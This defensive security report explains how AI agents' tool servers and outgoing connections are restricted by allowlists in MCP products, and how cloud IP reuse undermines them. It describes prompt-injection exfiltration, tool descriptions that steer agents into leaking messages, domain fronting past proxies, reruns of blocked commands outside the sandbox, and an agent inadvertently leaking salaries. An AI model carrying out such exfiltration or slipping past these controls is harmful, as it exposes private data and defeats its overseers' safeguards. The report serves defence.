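# Network location as a proxy for trust in AI agents' tools

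## Tool servers, addresses and the case for an allowlist

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools, with some freedom over which calls to make. A tool might search a mailbox, query a database or issue an invoice, and the program behind it often runs on somebody else's computer. Whoever deploys the agent has to decide which of these programs it may use, and many organisations do this with an allowlist. A person reviews a service and records its network location (its IP address, domain name or URL), and software blocks every location not on the list. An allowlist uses location as evidence that a service is safe to use, and the strength of that evidence depends on who controls the address and what they do there after the review.

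### How an agent calls a tool

Agents commonly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI services. Anthropic lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code among MCP's adopters, according to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, though downloads are a loose measure of use.

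The agent application, which MCP's documents call the "host", runs the model and connects it to tools offered by a tool server. To use a tool, the model produces text that names it. The application decides whether to act on that text and opens any connection to the server, so it is a natural place to put an allowlist.

For example, an accounting firm's agent might use an invoice service. An outside company, the publisher, runs the tool server at mcp.invoices.example, on a rented cloud machine with the IP address 203.0.113.10. (Internet standards reserve both for examples, so no real business has them.) A bookkeeper asks the agent which of a paper supplier's invoices are unpaid.

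The application sends the server a request named `tools/list`. The server replies with a definition for each tool, which includes a name such as `find_invoices`, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The application combines these with the definitions from every other server it has connected to and shows them to the model. The model picks `find_invoices` and writes the arguments, here the supplier's name and a payment status. The application sends the tool's name and arguments to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server looks up the invoices and returns a result, usually text, which the application passes to the model. The model then answers the bookkeeper or chooses another call. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the same exchange with a weather tool.

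Before the model calls `find_invoices`, all its information about the tool comes from the publisher, which gives the publisher some influence over the model's choices. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's set of tools to change over time. The publisher needs no one's approval to change anything. The server suggests how long an application should treat each list of tools as current (five minutes in the specification's example), and the application can fetch a new list after that. A server can also announce changes, but only to applications that have opened a channel for such announcements.

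The same specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. It does require applications to distrust a server's optional notes about how a tool behaves unless they come from "trusted servers", but it gives no procedure for deciding which servers are trusted. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) identifies the central gap in MCP as the lack of a step where the application decides whether it may use a given server at all. Metere's company builds an agent product that fills this gap, which helps explain the emphasis, but the description of the protocol is accurate. An allowlist is the simplest way to add the missing step.

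### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, or channels for carrying messages. With stdio, the application starts the tool server as a process on the user's machine and exchanges lines of text with it. Claude Desktop runs a file-reading server this way. Such a server has no network location to approve, so the firm approves a piece of code instead, ideally in one particular version.

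A remote server is an independent process that many customers share. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that the server has a single URL, and that the application sends each message there as a separate HTTP request. The error-tracking company Sentry, for example, runs a remote server on its own platform. A firm that uses such a server never sees its code, and often has only the address to put on an allowlist.

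The NSA advises organisations to prefer a local server for private data. This keeps the data on their own machines, but it also means running a stranger's code there. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) point out in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that whoever controls a malicious local server can execute arbitrary code on the user's machine. A local process can also open its own internet connections, so a local server is not necessarily offline.

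The July 2026 revision of MCP loosened the tie between a remote address and any one machine. It removed the opening handshake and the sessions that linked one request to the next, so any request can now go to any copy of the server behind a load balancer, a device that spreads traffic over several machines. This makes large services easier to run, but it also means that mcp.invoices.example could be one computer or fifty, and nothing in the protocol ties a request to the machine that answered the previous one.

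### What an address and a certificate establish

An IP address is the number that routers use to deliver traffic to a machine. The cloud provider lends 203.0.113.10 to the invoice company along with the machine. A domain name is a label that someone registers for a limited, renewable period. The Domain Name System (DNS) matches domain names to IP addresses. To reach mcp.invoices.example, the application queries a DNS server for the matching IP address, receives 203.0.113.10 and connects there. Whoever controls the domain's DNS records can change that address at any time. DNS allows this by design so that the company can move to a new machine without telling its customers. The lookup returns only an address, with no information about who is using the machine.

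When a URL starts with "https", the application connects using TLS (Transport Layer Security), which encrypts the traffic and requires the server to present a certificate. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a particular public key belongs to a particular domain name. The application verifies the authority's signature, checks that the certificate matches the domain name in the URL, and makes the server prove that it holds the matching private key.

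Certificate authorities follow common rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. According to Mozilla's *Non-Standard Email Address Prefixes for Domain Ownership Validation*, an authority must validate that the applicant "owns or controls the domain name" in the certificate. An applicant can show this by, for example, publishing a value the authority chooses in the domain's DNS records.

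A valid certificate for mcp.invoices.example proves that the applicant controlled that name when the authority last checked, and that the machine now answering holds the matching key. Together with encryption, it gives the firm good reason to believe that nobody is reading or altering the traffic in transit. It does not show whether the name has changed hands since the check, what software the machine runs, or whether the people running it are honest. As Metere writes, "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." The rules also define classes of certificate for which the authority validates an organisation or an individual as well as the domain. These give the firm a legal identity, which helps if it ever needs to sue, but a company whose identity has been validated can still run a bad tool.

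### Prompt injection and exfiltration

Prompt injection and exfiltration are the two kinds of harm discussed below. Prompt injection happens when a model follows text in data or tool output as if it were an instruction from its user. The user's request, the tool definitions and the tool results all reach the model as text, and models do not reliably distinguish instructions from material to read. Errico and colleagues describe a support ticket in which a supposed customer asks the agent to gather internal logs and upload them to an outside address. The ticket is an attempt at exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone not entitled to it. They use the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The accounting firm's agent has all three, because it reads the ledgers, suppliers write the text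 on the invoices, and every tool call sends data out of the building.

### Two allowlists that people confuse

A server allowlist is a list of the tool servers that an agent application may load. If a firm's list contains only mcp.invoices.example, an employee cannot connect a free currency converter found online.

An egress allowlist is a list of destinations that an agent's code may connect to. Many agents write and run small programs, and a program that reconciles two spreadsheets can also connect to the internet without going through a tool server. A firewall or proxy between that program and the network enforces the list. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that permits "specific resource URLs and access methods" for outgoing connections.

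Neither allowlist replaces the other. If the firm has only a server allowlist, a script that the agent wrote because of a prompt injection can send the ledger anywhere. An egress allowlist alone still lets an employee load an unreviewed local server, or an unreviewed remote one hosted at a permitted destination. Products differ in which list they offer and when they check it. Even with both lists, the firm can't control what happens to data after the invoice server receives it. The publisher's machine can forward the data to anyone, and only the connection to the approved address passes through the firm's proxy.

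There is still a good case for a server allowlist, because without one, whoever is using the agent chooses its servers. Errico and colleagues found two packages on a public code index named as if they were Slack's tool server, at a time when Slack had published none. The official MCP registry doesn't solve this problem, because it checks that publishers control a code repository or a domain but does not review their code. A bad server can also endanger the good ones connected to the same agent. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp tool. The malicious server's tool descriptions alone steered the agent into exposing the user's messages. This was possible because the model reads the tool definitions from all its servers together, and an allowlist would have kept an unreviewed server out.

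Another advantage of an allowlist is that ordinary code checks it. An attacker who can inject text may persuade a model to connect to a new server, and Metere includes this among the attacker capabilities to plan for. The code compares the server's URL with a list of approved URLs, and the result doesn't depend on what the model has read.

The six agencies therefore recommend an allowlist of approved "tools and versions that are regularly verified as secure". The firm can follow that advice closely for a local server because it has the code. For a remote server, it usually has no version to pin and no code to verify, so it has to rely on the address instead.

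### From an approved address to a safe call

Spelled out for the accounting firm, the reasoning that lets an address do this work has four premises:

1. The address still belongs to the party that the firm reviewed.
2. That party controls everything sent and received there.
3. Its server still offers the tools that the firm reviewed.
4. A reviewed party's tool is safe for this call, with this data.

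Therefore the call is safe.

Few security teams would endorse this argument as written. The six agencies tell organisations to overlap several controls rather than rely on one, and a team that does so can treat its allowlist as a coarse first filter. But an application that lets calls to an approved server through with no further check depends on the inference, whatever the people who wrote the list believe. The conclusion also follows only if all four premises are true at the time of the call, and the firm did its review earlier, perhaps a year earlier. The agencies warn more generally that if a system evaluates permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

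An allowlist assumes that the invoice company still controls the address or domain the firm approved, but the firm doesn't see the arrangements that keep this true. If the company gives up its cloud machine, the provider can assign 203.0.113.10 to another customer. If it forgets to renew its domain, someone else can register it. In either case, the entry on the firm's list would stay the same but could lead to a server controlled by someone the firm doesn't know.

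Even when the right publisher owns an address and nobody has broken in, the publisher may not control what passes through it. For example, suppliers write the descriptions and notes on their own invoices. When the publisher's server returns that text unchanged, the model receives words from people the firm never reviewed, sent from an approved location. The NSA advises treating every tool output as untrusted, including output from vetted components.

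Suppose the firm approved a server that could only look up invoices, and the publisher later adds a tool that deletes them. Metere observes that a typical application shows the model every tool a server advertises, so admitting the server also admits all of its present and future tools. As a remedy, Metere proposes pairing a signed document about the server with a separate list of permitted tools. According to the NSA, a connected server can often change its capabilities or its access to data without new approval.

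The last premise would be doubtful even if addresses never changed hands and software never changed. Suppose the agent, trying to match payments to suppliers, pastes the firm's whole ledger, including salaries, into a search field of `find_invoices`. Even if the server is the right one, the tool is the one the firm reviewed, and the publisher is honest, the call discloses the salaries to an outside company. Errico and colleagues call such an agent an inadvertent adversary, whose calls are well formed and break no policy but cause harm through what the agent combines. An allowlist of addresses can't distinguish that call from a harmless one, because both go to mcp.invoices.example.

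## How agent products enforce allowlists

In current agent products, an allowlist is a set of text patterns in a settings file. The software enforces it by comparing those patterns with the text of either the URL in a tool server's configuration or the hostname that a program tries to reach. Products differ in how they make this comparison and in what it does not cover.

### Checking a tool server before it loads

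Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users connect any tool server by default. Anthropic reviews the servers in its own directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security. An administrator can restrict which servers users can connect by adding an allowlist and a denylist to the organisation's managed settings. If the accounting firm has done this and a bookkeeper adds the invoice server, Claude Code runs three checks before loading it.

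By default, Claude Code first combines the allowlists from the organisation, a project's files and the bookkeeper's own settings, so a bookkeeper can add an unapproved currency converter to a personal allowlist. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a second setting, `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore every allowlist except the managed one. Denylists merge either way, since an extra deny entry can only narrow access.

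Next comes the denylist. If the server matches any entry on it, Claude Code blocks the server, and no allow entry can override that.

The allowlist check comes last. If nobody has set an allowlist, every server that passed the denylist loads. Otherwise, a server must match an entry, which can identify a remote server by its URL, a local server by the command that starts it, or either kind by its name. If the list contains any URL entry, every remote server must match a URL entry, and a matching name is not enough. Command entries have the same effect on local servers.

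Claude Code repeats the allowlist checks when a user reconnects a server or re-enables a disabled one. Until then, a server that has passed can answer any number of tool calls without another check.

Some servers skip the allowlist, including those the organisation deploys itself and built-in ones such as the server that controls the Chrome browser. Servers that another program registers inside the Claude Code process skip all three checks. Exempting the organisation's own servers is reasonable because the administrator has already chosen them, but it means the allowlist does not list every server that can load.

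If a firm needs only a few tools, its administrator can take the simpler option of deploying a file named `managed-mcp.json`. Claude Code then loads only the servers in that file and any others the administrator provides, and users can't add their own. To test the restriction, the administrator can try to add a server at a made-up URL, which Claude Code should reject before contacting anything.

### What counts as a match

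The name is the weakest of the three identifiers. The user types it when adding a server, so if the firm approves the name `invoices`, the bookkeeper can call the currency converter `invoices` and load it. Anthropic warns that a name entry "is not a security control", and GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* uses nearly the same words about its own product. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* explains that whoever writes the configuration supplies the name, so it doesn't verify the command, the endpoint, or the publisher.

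A command entry is stricter, because Claude Code requires the same command with exactly the same arguments in the same order. But it does not compare the environment variables set for the server, some of which change what code loads. A matching command can also run different code at different times. The sample policy in GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* allows `npx @playwright/mcp@latest`, which runs whichever version of the package is newest that day.

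In Claude Code, an allowlist entry can identify a remote server by its URL, such as `https://mcp.invoices.example/mcp` for an invoice server. Claude Code ignores capitalization in the hostname but not in the path, and it accepts `*` as a wildcard. If the entry gives the full hostname but no port (the number that separates services on one machine), it covers only the default port, which is 443 for "https" URLs. If the hostname contains a wildcard, the entry covers every port.

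| Allowlist entry | `https://mcp.invoices.example/mcp` | `https://mcp.invoices.example:8443/mcp` | `https://test.invoices.example/mcp` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://mcp.invoices.example/*` | allowed | blocked | blocked |
| `https://mcp.invoices.example:*/*` | allowed | allowed | blocked |
| `https://*.invoices.example/*` | allowed | allowed | allowed |

An administrator might use the entry in the bottom row to avoid adding another line when the publisher adds a second subdomain. That entry also allows every port on every subdomain, including any unfinished test server. On a denylist, an entry with the full hostname and no port blocks too little, because the port rule makes it block port 443 but leave 8443 open.

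### GitHub's two methods

In August 2026 GitHub released enterprise allowlists for Copilot, its coding assistant, with the same three kinds of entry. Copilot differs from Claude Code mainly in how it combines lists. When several sources define an allowlist, Copilot requires a server to pass every one, so a second list can only narrow the first. By default, Claude Code merges the lists, so a user's list can widen the administrator's. GitHub's rule seems the better default, because if an administrator forgets a setting, the result is too little access instead of too much.

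Copilot converts each pattern and URL to a standard form before comparing them. It lowercases the hostname, decodes percent-encoded characters and removes a trailing dot, so nobody can get past a deny entry by spelling the same host differently. If the policy is malformed, Copilot blocks servers.

GitHub's older method uses a registry, a catalogue of tool servers that the company hosts. When an administrator selects "Registry only", Copilot is supposed to block everything outside the catalogue. In *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025), GitHub said it checked remote servers against both name and URL, and called this "strict enforcement". The current documentation, *MCP private registry enforcement*, describes a weaker check that matches only the name or ID and that users can get around by editing configuration files. It is safer for administrators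 to plan on the weaker description. GitHub now recommends the managed settings instead, and *MCP server usage in your company* lists the registry method as "not prioritized for development". In recent versions of Visual Studio Code, a server in the registry but not on the managed allowlist stays blocked.

At launch, the new allowlist worked only in the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and Visual Studio Code. Visual Studio Code can also run agent sessions built on Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which cannot enforce Copilot's settings. Microsoft therefore disables those sessions by default wherever managed settings apply. An administrator can re-enable them, but they then run without the allowlist.

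GitHub documents two further gaps. Copilot's built-in servers are exempt from deny rules. When Copilot runs in the cloud, the lists also don't apply to tool servers that a code repository defines in its custom agent profiles. For those, GitHub suggests using the cloud firewall, an egress allowlist, to block the domains that the servers need in order to start.

### Checking where an agent's code connects

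Claude Code enforces an egress allowlist through its sandbox, an operating-system boundary around the shell commands the model runs. The sandbox is off by default. Suppose the firm has turned it on, and the agent writes a script to reconcile two spreadsheets. Because of a prompt injection, the script also tries to upload both files to `files.example`, which is not on the firm's list.

A script in Claude Code's sandbox has no direct route to the network. On Linux, it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to Claude Code's proxy, a program that runs on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and relays traffic. Claude Code points programs to the proxy through standard settings. According to Anthropic, programs that ignore those settings, including most database drivers, can't connect even to an allowed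 host.

The proxy receives the request and compares the hostname with the firm's allowed and denied domains. The list of allowed domains starts empty. A match on the denied list always means refusal, but what happens to a host on neither list depends on the configuration:

- In the ordinary interactive modes, Claude Code asks the user, who can allow the host for the session or permanently.
- In auto mode, where a second model called a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, Claude has to name the hosts a command needs, and the classifier judges them along with the command.
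- In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy lets the connection through.
- If the administrator has locked the list, the proxy refuses in every mode.

With the same allowlist, the upload to `files.example` could fail, succeed, or depend on whether a bookkeeper approves it, and it is certain to be refused only if the list is locked.

When a hostname matches the allowlist, the proxy looks up its IP addresses and refuses the connection if the name resolves only to local ones, such as the address of the user's own machine. This protects services that trust any local connection. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to any address an allowed hostname resolved to.

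In the sandbox's list, a hostname without a port covers every port on that host, but in the same product's server allowlist, a full hostname without a port covers only the default port.

### Codex and Docker

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, blocks network access for commands by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate switches. One gives commands network access, and the other starts a proxy that applies domain rules. If only the first is on, commands have "unrestricted direct outbound access". If both are on, the proxy blocks every external destination until someone adds a rule to allow it, and deny rules override allow rules.

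Codex's proxy also checks the IP address behind each hostname, and blocks the connection if the lookup fails or returns a non-public address. OpenAI acknowledges that this reduces the risk of DNS rebinding but doesn't eliminate it, because a hostname can resolve to a harmless address during the check and to a different one when the connection opens. To rule this out, the proxy would have to connect to the exact address it had checked.

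OpenAI also applies these controls to the agents its own staff use. OpenAI (2026) published a sample of the policy, which allows its own domains and a Microsoft login page, denies the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Docker Sandboxes runs the agent inside a small virtual machine. Docker's *Local policy* explains that every outbound TCP request, which includes all ordinary web traffic, passes through a proxy on the user's machine. The user starts from one of three presets. "Open" allows everything, "Balanced" allows a built-in list of common development sites, and "Locked Down" has no built-in list. Under the last two, Docker blocks an unlisted destination and asks the user whether to allow it. Even under "Locked Down", a kit (a package of settings for a particular agent) can add its own allow rules.

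Docker's *Policy concepts* also describes rules that specify an HTTP method and path as well as a hostname, so a policy can allow reading from a service but not writing to it. Where such rules apply, Docker blocks any connection that its proxy can't inspect. These rules would do little for the accounting firm, because every call to the invoice server goes to the same URL, and only a rule based on the message's contents can distinguish one tool from another.

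The same wildcard can match different domains in different products. In Codex, `*.invoices.example` matches subdomains but not `invoices.example` itself. In Docker, it matches only one level of subdomain, so it allows `mcp.invoices.example` but not `eu.mcp.invoices.example`. In Copilot's permission rules for network access, it matches both the subdomains and the bare domain. A firm that copies its list from one product to another may end up with a different policy. Docker provides a command that reports whether the current policy allows a given URL, and testing URLs with it is probably more reliable than reading the pattern.

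### What the sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's tools for reading files, fetching web pages and searching the web run outside the sandbox under separate permission rules, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the web fetch tool. Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access.

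If the invoice company offered a local version of its server and the accounting firm approved the command that starts it, the server could connect to any destination, even one that isn't on the sandbox's allowlist, because of that last exclusion.

Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine. Copilot has a managed setting that requires local tool servers to run in its sandbox. On Windows, however, Copilot relies on programs to respect its proxy settings, so its host rules offer weaker protection against programs that connect directly.

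Claude Code runs commands outside a sandbox in several situations. On Windows, it has no sandbox outside the Linux subsystem. On other systems, if a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has configured it to exit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can try to rerun it outside, and in some configurations an existing permission rule approves this without a prompt. An administrator can change settings to prevent both the reruns and the unsandboxed commands caused by missing components.

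By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check which hostname a script connects to but not what the script sends. If the firm allows a public hosting domain such as github.com, a script can upload the ledger to a stranger's account there. Docker's *Policies* gives the same warning about github.com.

The proxy also relies on the hostname the program supplies. Large hosting services run many sites on shared machines, so a program can name an allowed site in the visible part of a connection while its encrypted request is for another. This technique, called domain fronting, can send data to a different site from the one the proxy checked. Docker described the problem as inherent to HTTPS proxying in an earlier version of its documentation. Anthropic advises organisations that need a stronger guarantee to supply their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. The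 organisation would then have to install that proxy's certificate inside the sandbox and protect a machine that can read everything its agents send.

### The case for default denial

Despite these gaps, an allowlist can stop an agent from sending data to an attacker the firm has never heard of, which few other defences can do. If the fake support ticket that Errico and colleagues describe leads the agent to upload internal logs with a sandboxed command, a locked egress allowlist blocks the upload even if the firm hasn't recognised the ticket as malicious. A denylist would block it only if someone had already listed the destination address.

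If an allowlist permits only ten hosts, an attacker has to use one of them or find a flaw in the enforcement. Either may be possible, but ten hosts are few enough for a person to review.

As with a server allowlist, enforcement happens outside the model. The operating system applies the sandbox boundary to a running process, so the boundary "holds regardless of what the model chose to run", as Anthropic puts it. Docker's *AI governance* makes the same point about Docker's rules, which an agent inside the sandbox can't change. Claude Code's sandbox also stops commands from editing the files that hold its settings and its list of tool servers, because a command could otherwise add a server that runs outside the boundary.

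An allowlist is also easy to audit. A reviewer can read a short list in minutes and look up why each entry is there. Docker's log shows which hosts each sandbox contacted or failed to reach. Codex can export a record of each connection its proxy allowed or denied, and OpenAI uses these records to see how often its network sandbox blocks or prompts. With them, the company can notice a sudden run of refused connections, which could mean a broken script or an attempt to send data out.

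### Measured effects and costs

None of the vendor documents above reports how much exfiltration an allowlist prevents. OpenAI describes collecting block counts but gives no numbers. The available measurements test other defences. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the company's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff. These figures are a useful but imperfect comparison, because the classifier judges the whole action and an allowlist checks only its destination.

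Prompt-injection tests also don't show how much a domain allowlist helps. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against the Claude models tested in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review of approvals. These results combine the model's own resistance with the product's other safeguards, and no test condition varied only the domain list. A better experiment would run the same attacks with the egress allowlist on and off, and count the legitimate tasks that failed in each case.

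There is more evidence on the drawbacks of asking people for approval. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

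These numbers warrant some caution. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, and Anthropic published the study to support replacing human approval with its classifier. The prompts were also about commands, not network destinations. But if people treat prompts about unfamiliar domains similarly, an allowlist that prompts for approval is far weaker than one that blocks unlisted domains, and it gets weaker as prompts accumulate.

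Refusing connections to unlisted hosts can disrupt work. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. A package download fails until an administrator adds the host. Some common developer tools don't work inside Claude Code's sandbox at all, and the documented workaround is to run them outside it, where the domain list no longer applies. Users also look for ways to avoid interruptions. Before auto mode became the default, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. That mode also allows connections to unlisted hosts unless someone has locked the list.

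How much a strict list hinders an agent depends on what the agent does. An agent that only looks up invoices may need two or three hosts, so a locked list would rarely block its work. A coding agent needs package indexes, code hosts and cloud services, and every addition gives an attacker another permitted destination. Docker's Balanced preset covers all three. According to Docker's *Local policy*, since version 0.35.0 the preset has also included `*.blob.core.windows.net`, the domain under which Microsoft's cloud customers store their files.

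## IP addresses that pass from one tenant to another

A firm that allowlists an IP address assumes, first, that the address still belongs to the publisher it reviewed. But a public cloud provider can rent the address to another customer within an hour of the publisher giving it up.

### How a cloud provider reuses an address

IPv4 addresses, the four-number kind such as 203.0.113.10, are scarce, so a cloud provider keeps a pool of them and lends them out. When the invoice company starts a server, the provider picks a free address and forwards its traffic to that machine. *Secure IP Address Allocation at Cloud Scale* (Pauley, Domico and colleagues, 2025) explains that this forwarding happens inside the provider's own network, so the provider can switch an address to another customer's machine instantly. When the company shuts its server down, the address normally returns to the pool. Addresses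 return to the pool constantly, because many services start extra servers at busy hours and shut them down when demand falls.

Amazon chooses among its free addresses more or less at random, and waits about 30 minutes before reissuing one. Studies of Microsoft's and Google's clouds also found behaviour consistent with random assignment. A customer can reserve an address and keep it until someone releases it, but the accounting firm can't tell from the address alone whether the invoice company has reserved it.

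Reusing an IP address can harm the previous tenant mainly when references to the address remain in a settings file, a mobile app or a DNS record after the tenancy ends. Researchers use the term "cloud squatting" for taking over addresses to exploit these references.

Suppose the invoice company moves to a new server and releases 203.0.113.10. The effect on the accounting firm depends on how the firm recorded the address:

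- If the agent application connects to the bare address over unencrypted HTTP, its next tool call goes to the new tenant, along with any data the model put in it. The new tenant could also reply with its own tool definitions, which the model would read.
- If the application uses the domain name and the company has updated its DNS record, calls reach the right machine. But if the firm's firewall works with IP addresses, the old entry still lets the agent's code connect to a stranger.
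- If the company forgot to update its DNS record, calls go to the new tenant even though the firm used a domain name. Encryption may not help, because some certificate authorities accept control of the web server behind a name as proof of control of the name, as Pauley and McDaniel warn in *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks*.

### What arrived at 1.5 million used addresses

Pauley, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*, measured how much traffic meant for an IP address's previous tenant reaches the new one. They rented servers in us-east-1, an Amazon cloud region on the US East Coast, over 101 days beginning in March 2021. According to Penn State's *Cloud server leasing can leave sensitive data up for grabs* (2022), they kept each server for ten minutes before moving on to the next, and recorded whatever arrived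 without requesting anything.

Pauley and colleagues used just over 3 million servers and received 1.5 million different addresses. They estimated the size of the pool with a method ecologists use to count animals, in which frequent recaptures imply a small population. The estimate was about 2.8 million addresses, and by that estimate they had seen 56% of the pool. In the smallest of the region's five zones they reached 87%, and they received one address there 13 times. They limited themselves to 320 addresses every ten minutes, and the whole exercise cost $2,089.76.

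The servers received over 5 million messages from four of Amazon's cloud services. The most sensitive came from SNS, which delivers messages to a list of subscribers. A customer can subscribe an IP address to SNS, and the service keeps sending messages there after the customer gives up the address. Pauley and McDaniel report that in one case the messages contained real-time locations and personal details of a social services organisation's clients and staff. A financial company was sending transaction data to addresses it no longer controlled.

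Other traffic came from software outside Amazon's services, including databases, caches and mobile apps with an address written into their code. Much of it was unencrypted. The researchers also found 5,446 domains that still pointed to addresses their owners had released, 23 of them among the 1,000 most popular.

The causes were mostly mundane. In interviews, affected organisations told the researchers they knew little about how employees used and then abandoned dozens or hundreds of separate cloud accounts. Nobody was responsible for finding every reference to an address before releasing it. Finding them all is even harder for a tool server, because some of the references are in customers' settings files, which the publisher can't see.

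The study shows that criminals could have collected the data, but not that they did. Pauley and McDaniel's *Cloud Squatting* calls that an open question. The measurements come from one region of one provider, and they were made more than three years before MCP existed, so none of the traffic came from agents calling MCP servers. The closest match to such agents is probably the mobile apps, which kept contacting a stored address long after the service behind it had gone.

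In response, Amazon confirmed in August 2021 that it planned to warn customers who subscribe an IP address directly to an SNS channel, scan for existing mistakes and notify the customers concerned, and offer rules that block or repair such settings automatically. These measures help customers fix these settings inside Amazon's cloud, but they can't correct an old address on the accounting firm's allowlist, which Amazon has never seen.

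### Opportunistic and targeted attackers

Random assignment makes it hard to get one particular address and easy to get some useful address. Suppose a provider has N free addresses, somebody still refers to m of them, and an attacker draws k addresses at random. Each draw misses all m with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − m/N)^k

If 1,000 of a million free addresses are still in use by somebody, an attacker who makes 1,000 draws has about a 63% chance of getting at least one of those 1,000. If the attacker wants one particular address, the chance falls to 0.1%.

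One address in 1,000 is an assumption, but it doesn't look too high. The 2022 study found roughly one exploitable domain for every 280 addresses, before counting cloud services and apps. Several domains can share an address, so the rate per address could be lower. At that study's pace and average cost, 1,000 draws would take about half an hour and cost less than a dollar.

An opportunistic attacker therefore doesn't need to have heard of the accounting firm. The attacker collects addresses, waits for connections, and then works out whose data has arrived. Being small or obscure doesn't protect a firm, because its own agent reveals the mistake by calling the old address.

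A stale firewall entry is less exposed. Nothing connects to the old address automatically, so only an attacker who can already influence the agent's code and obtains that exact address can use the entry. The odds of obtaining it are poor, though they improve with repeated attempts. An attacker would need about 693,000 draws for an even chance of getting one particular address out of a million. At the study's pace, that would take 15 days and cost around $480, assuming the address stays free throughout. In practice, another customer may take it first. The attacker also has to know that the publisher has released the address.

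### Safer ways to assign addresses

A provider can worsen these odds by changing how it chooses which free address to hand out. Pauley and colleagues built a simulator to compare policies. Their simulated customers rent more servers at some times of day than at others, and have a 10% chance of leaving a reference behind when they release an address. References tend to last longer if the customer held the address for a long time. The simulated attacker uses either a single account or an unlimited number, which could be opened with stolen payment cards, for example, and holds up to 60 addresses per account for ten minutes each.

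They compared four policies:

- **Random** assignment, the current practice, picks any address that has been free for at least 30 minutes.
- **Least recently used** picks the address that has been free longest, which gives old references more time to disappear.
- **Tagging**, which the 2022 study proposed, first offers customers the addresses they themselves released. An attacker with one account keeps getting the same addresses back.
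- **Scan segmentation**, the new proposal, adds a record of how long each customer usually keeps an address. Scanning is affordable only if the attacker releases addresses quickly, so the policy gives quick releasers the addresses that earlier customers also held briefly, or that have been free for a long time.

Tagging and scan segmentation both almost eliminated the supply of new addresses to an attacker with a single account. Tagging began to fail when the attacker had more than about 20 accounts. With unlimited accounts, tagging produced a 46.0% reduction, compared with random assignment, in the share of draws that yielded a new address with a leftover reference, and scan segmentation produced an 83.8% reduction.

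In the worked example, an 83.8% lower chance per draw would cut the opportunist's chance of success over 1,000 draws from 63% to about 15%. The opportunist could get back to 63% by making about 6,200 draws, which is still cheap. The policy makes scanning slower and more expensive but doesn't make an old address safe to trust.

These percentages come from a simulation, though the researchers tested parts of it against real data. Three years of stray web traffic matched their assumption about how long references last, with a time scale of 180 days. They also replayed 24 million job records from Google's computing clusters, treating each job as if it had a public address, and scan segmentation again performed well. The policy disadvantages honest newcomers, who look like attackers until they have a track record and may receive addresses that attackers recently used. No major provider had adopted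 it when the paper appeared. Amazon already records each address's previous tenant and lets that customer recover a released address if nobody else has taken it.

More recent measurements suggest that misdirected traffic persists. Kempen, Mok and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation*, ran 336 silent servers on five clouds in April 2025 and found some traffic that was apparently meant for earlier tenants. Average traffic per address fell by about a fifth over two and a half weeks, which is consistent with old references gradually disappearing. The estimate is rough because only Amazon's cloud, of the three largest, showed a statistically significant fall, and a steep drop at a smaller provider, Vultr, came mainly from one network that sent bursts of traffic and then stopped. The researchers measured packets, so their figures don't show how much of the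 traffic was sensitive.

A new tenant can inherit attacks drawn by the previous tenant's services, as well as data. *Cloud Watching* (Izhikevich et al., 2023) found that addresses that had once hosted services listed in search engines for internet-connected machines attracted seven times as many exploits as addresses that never had.

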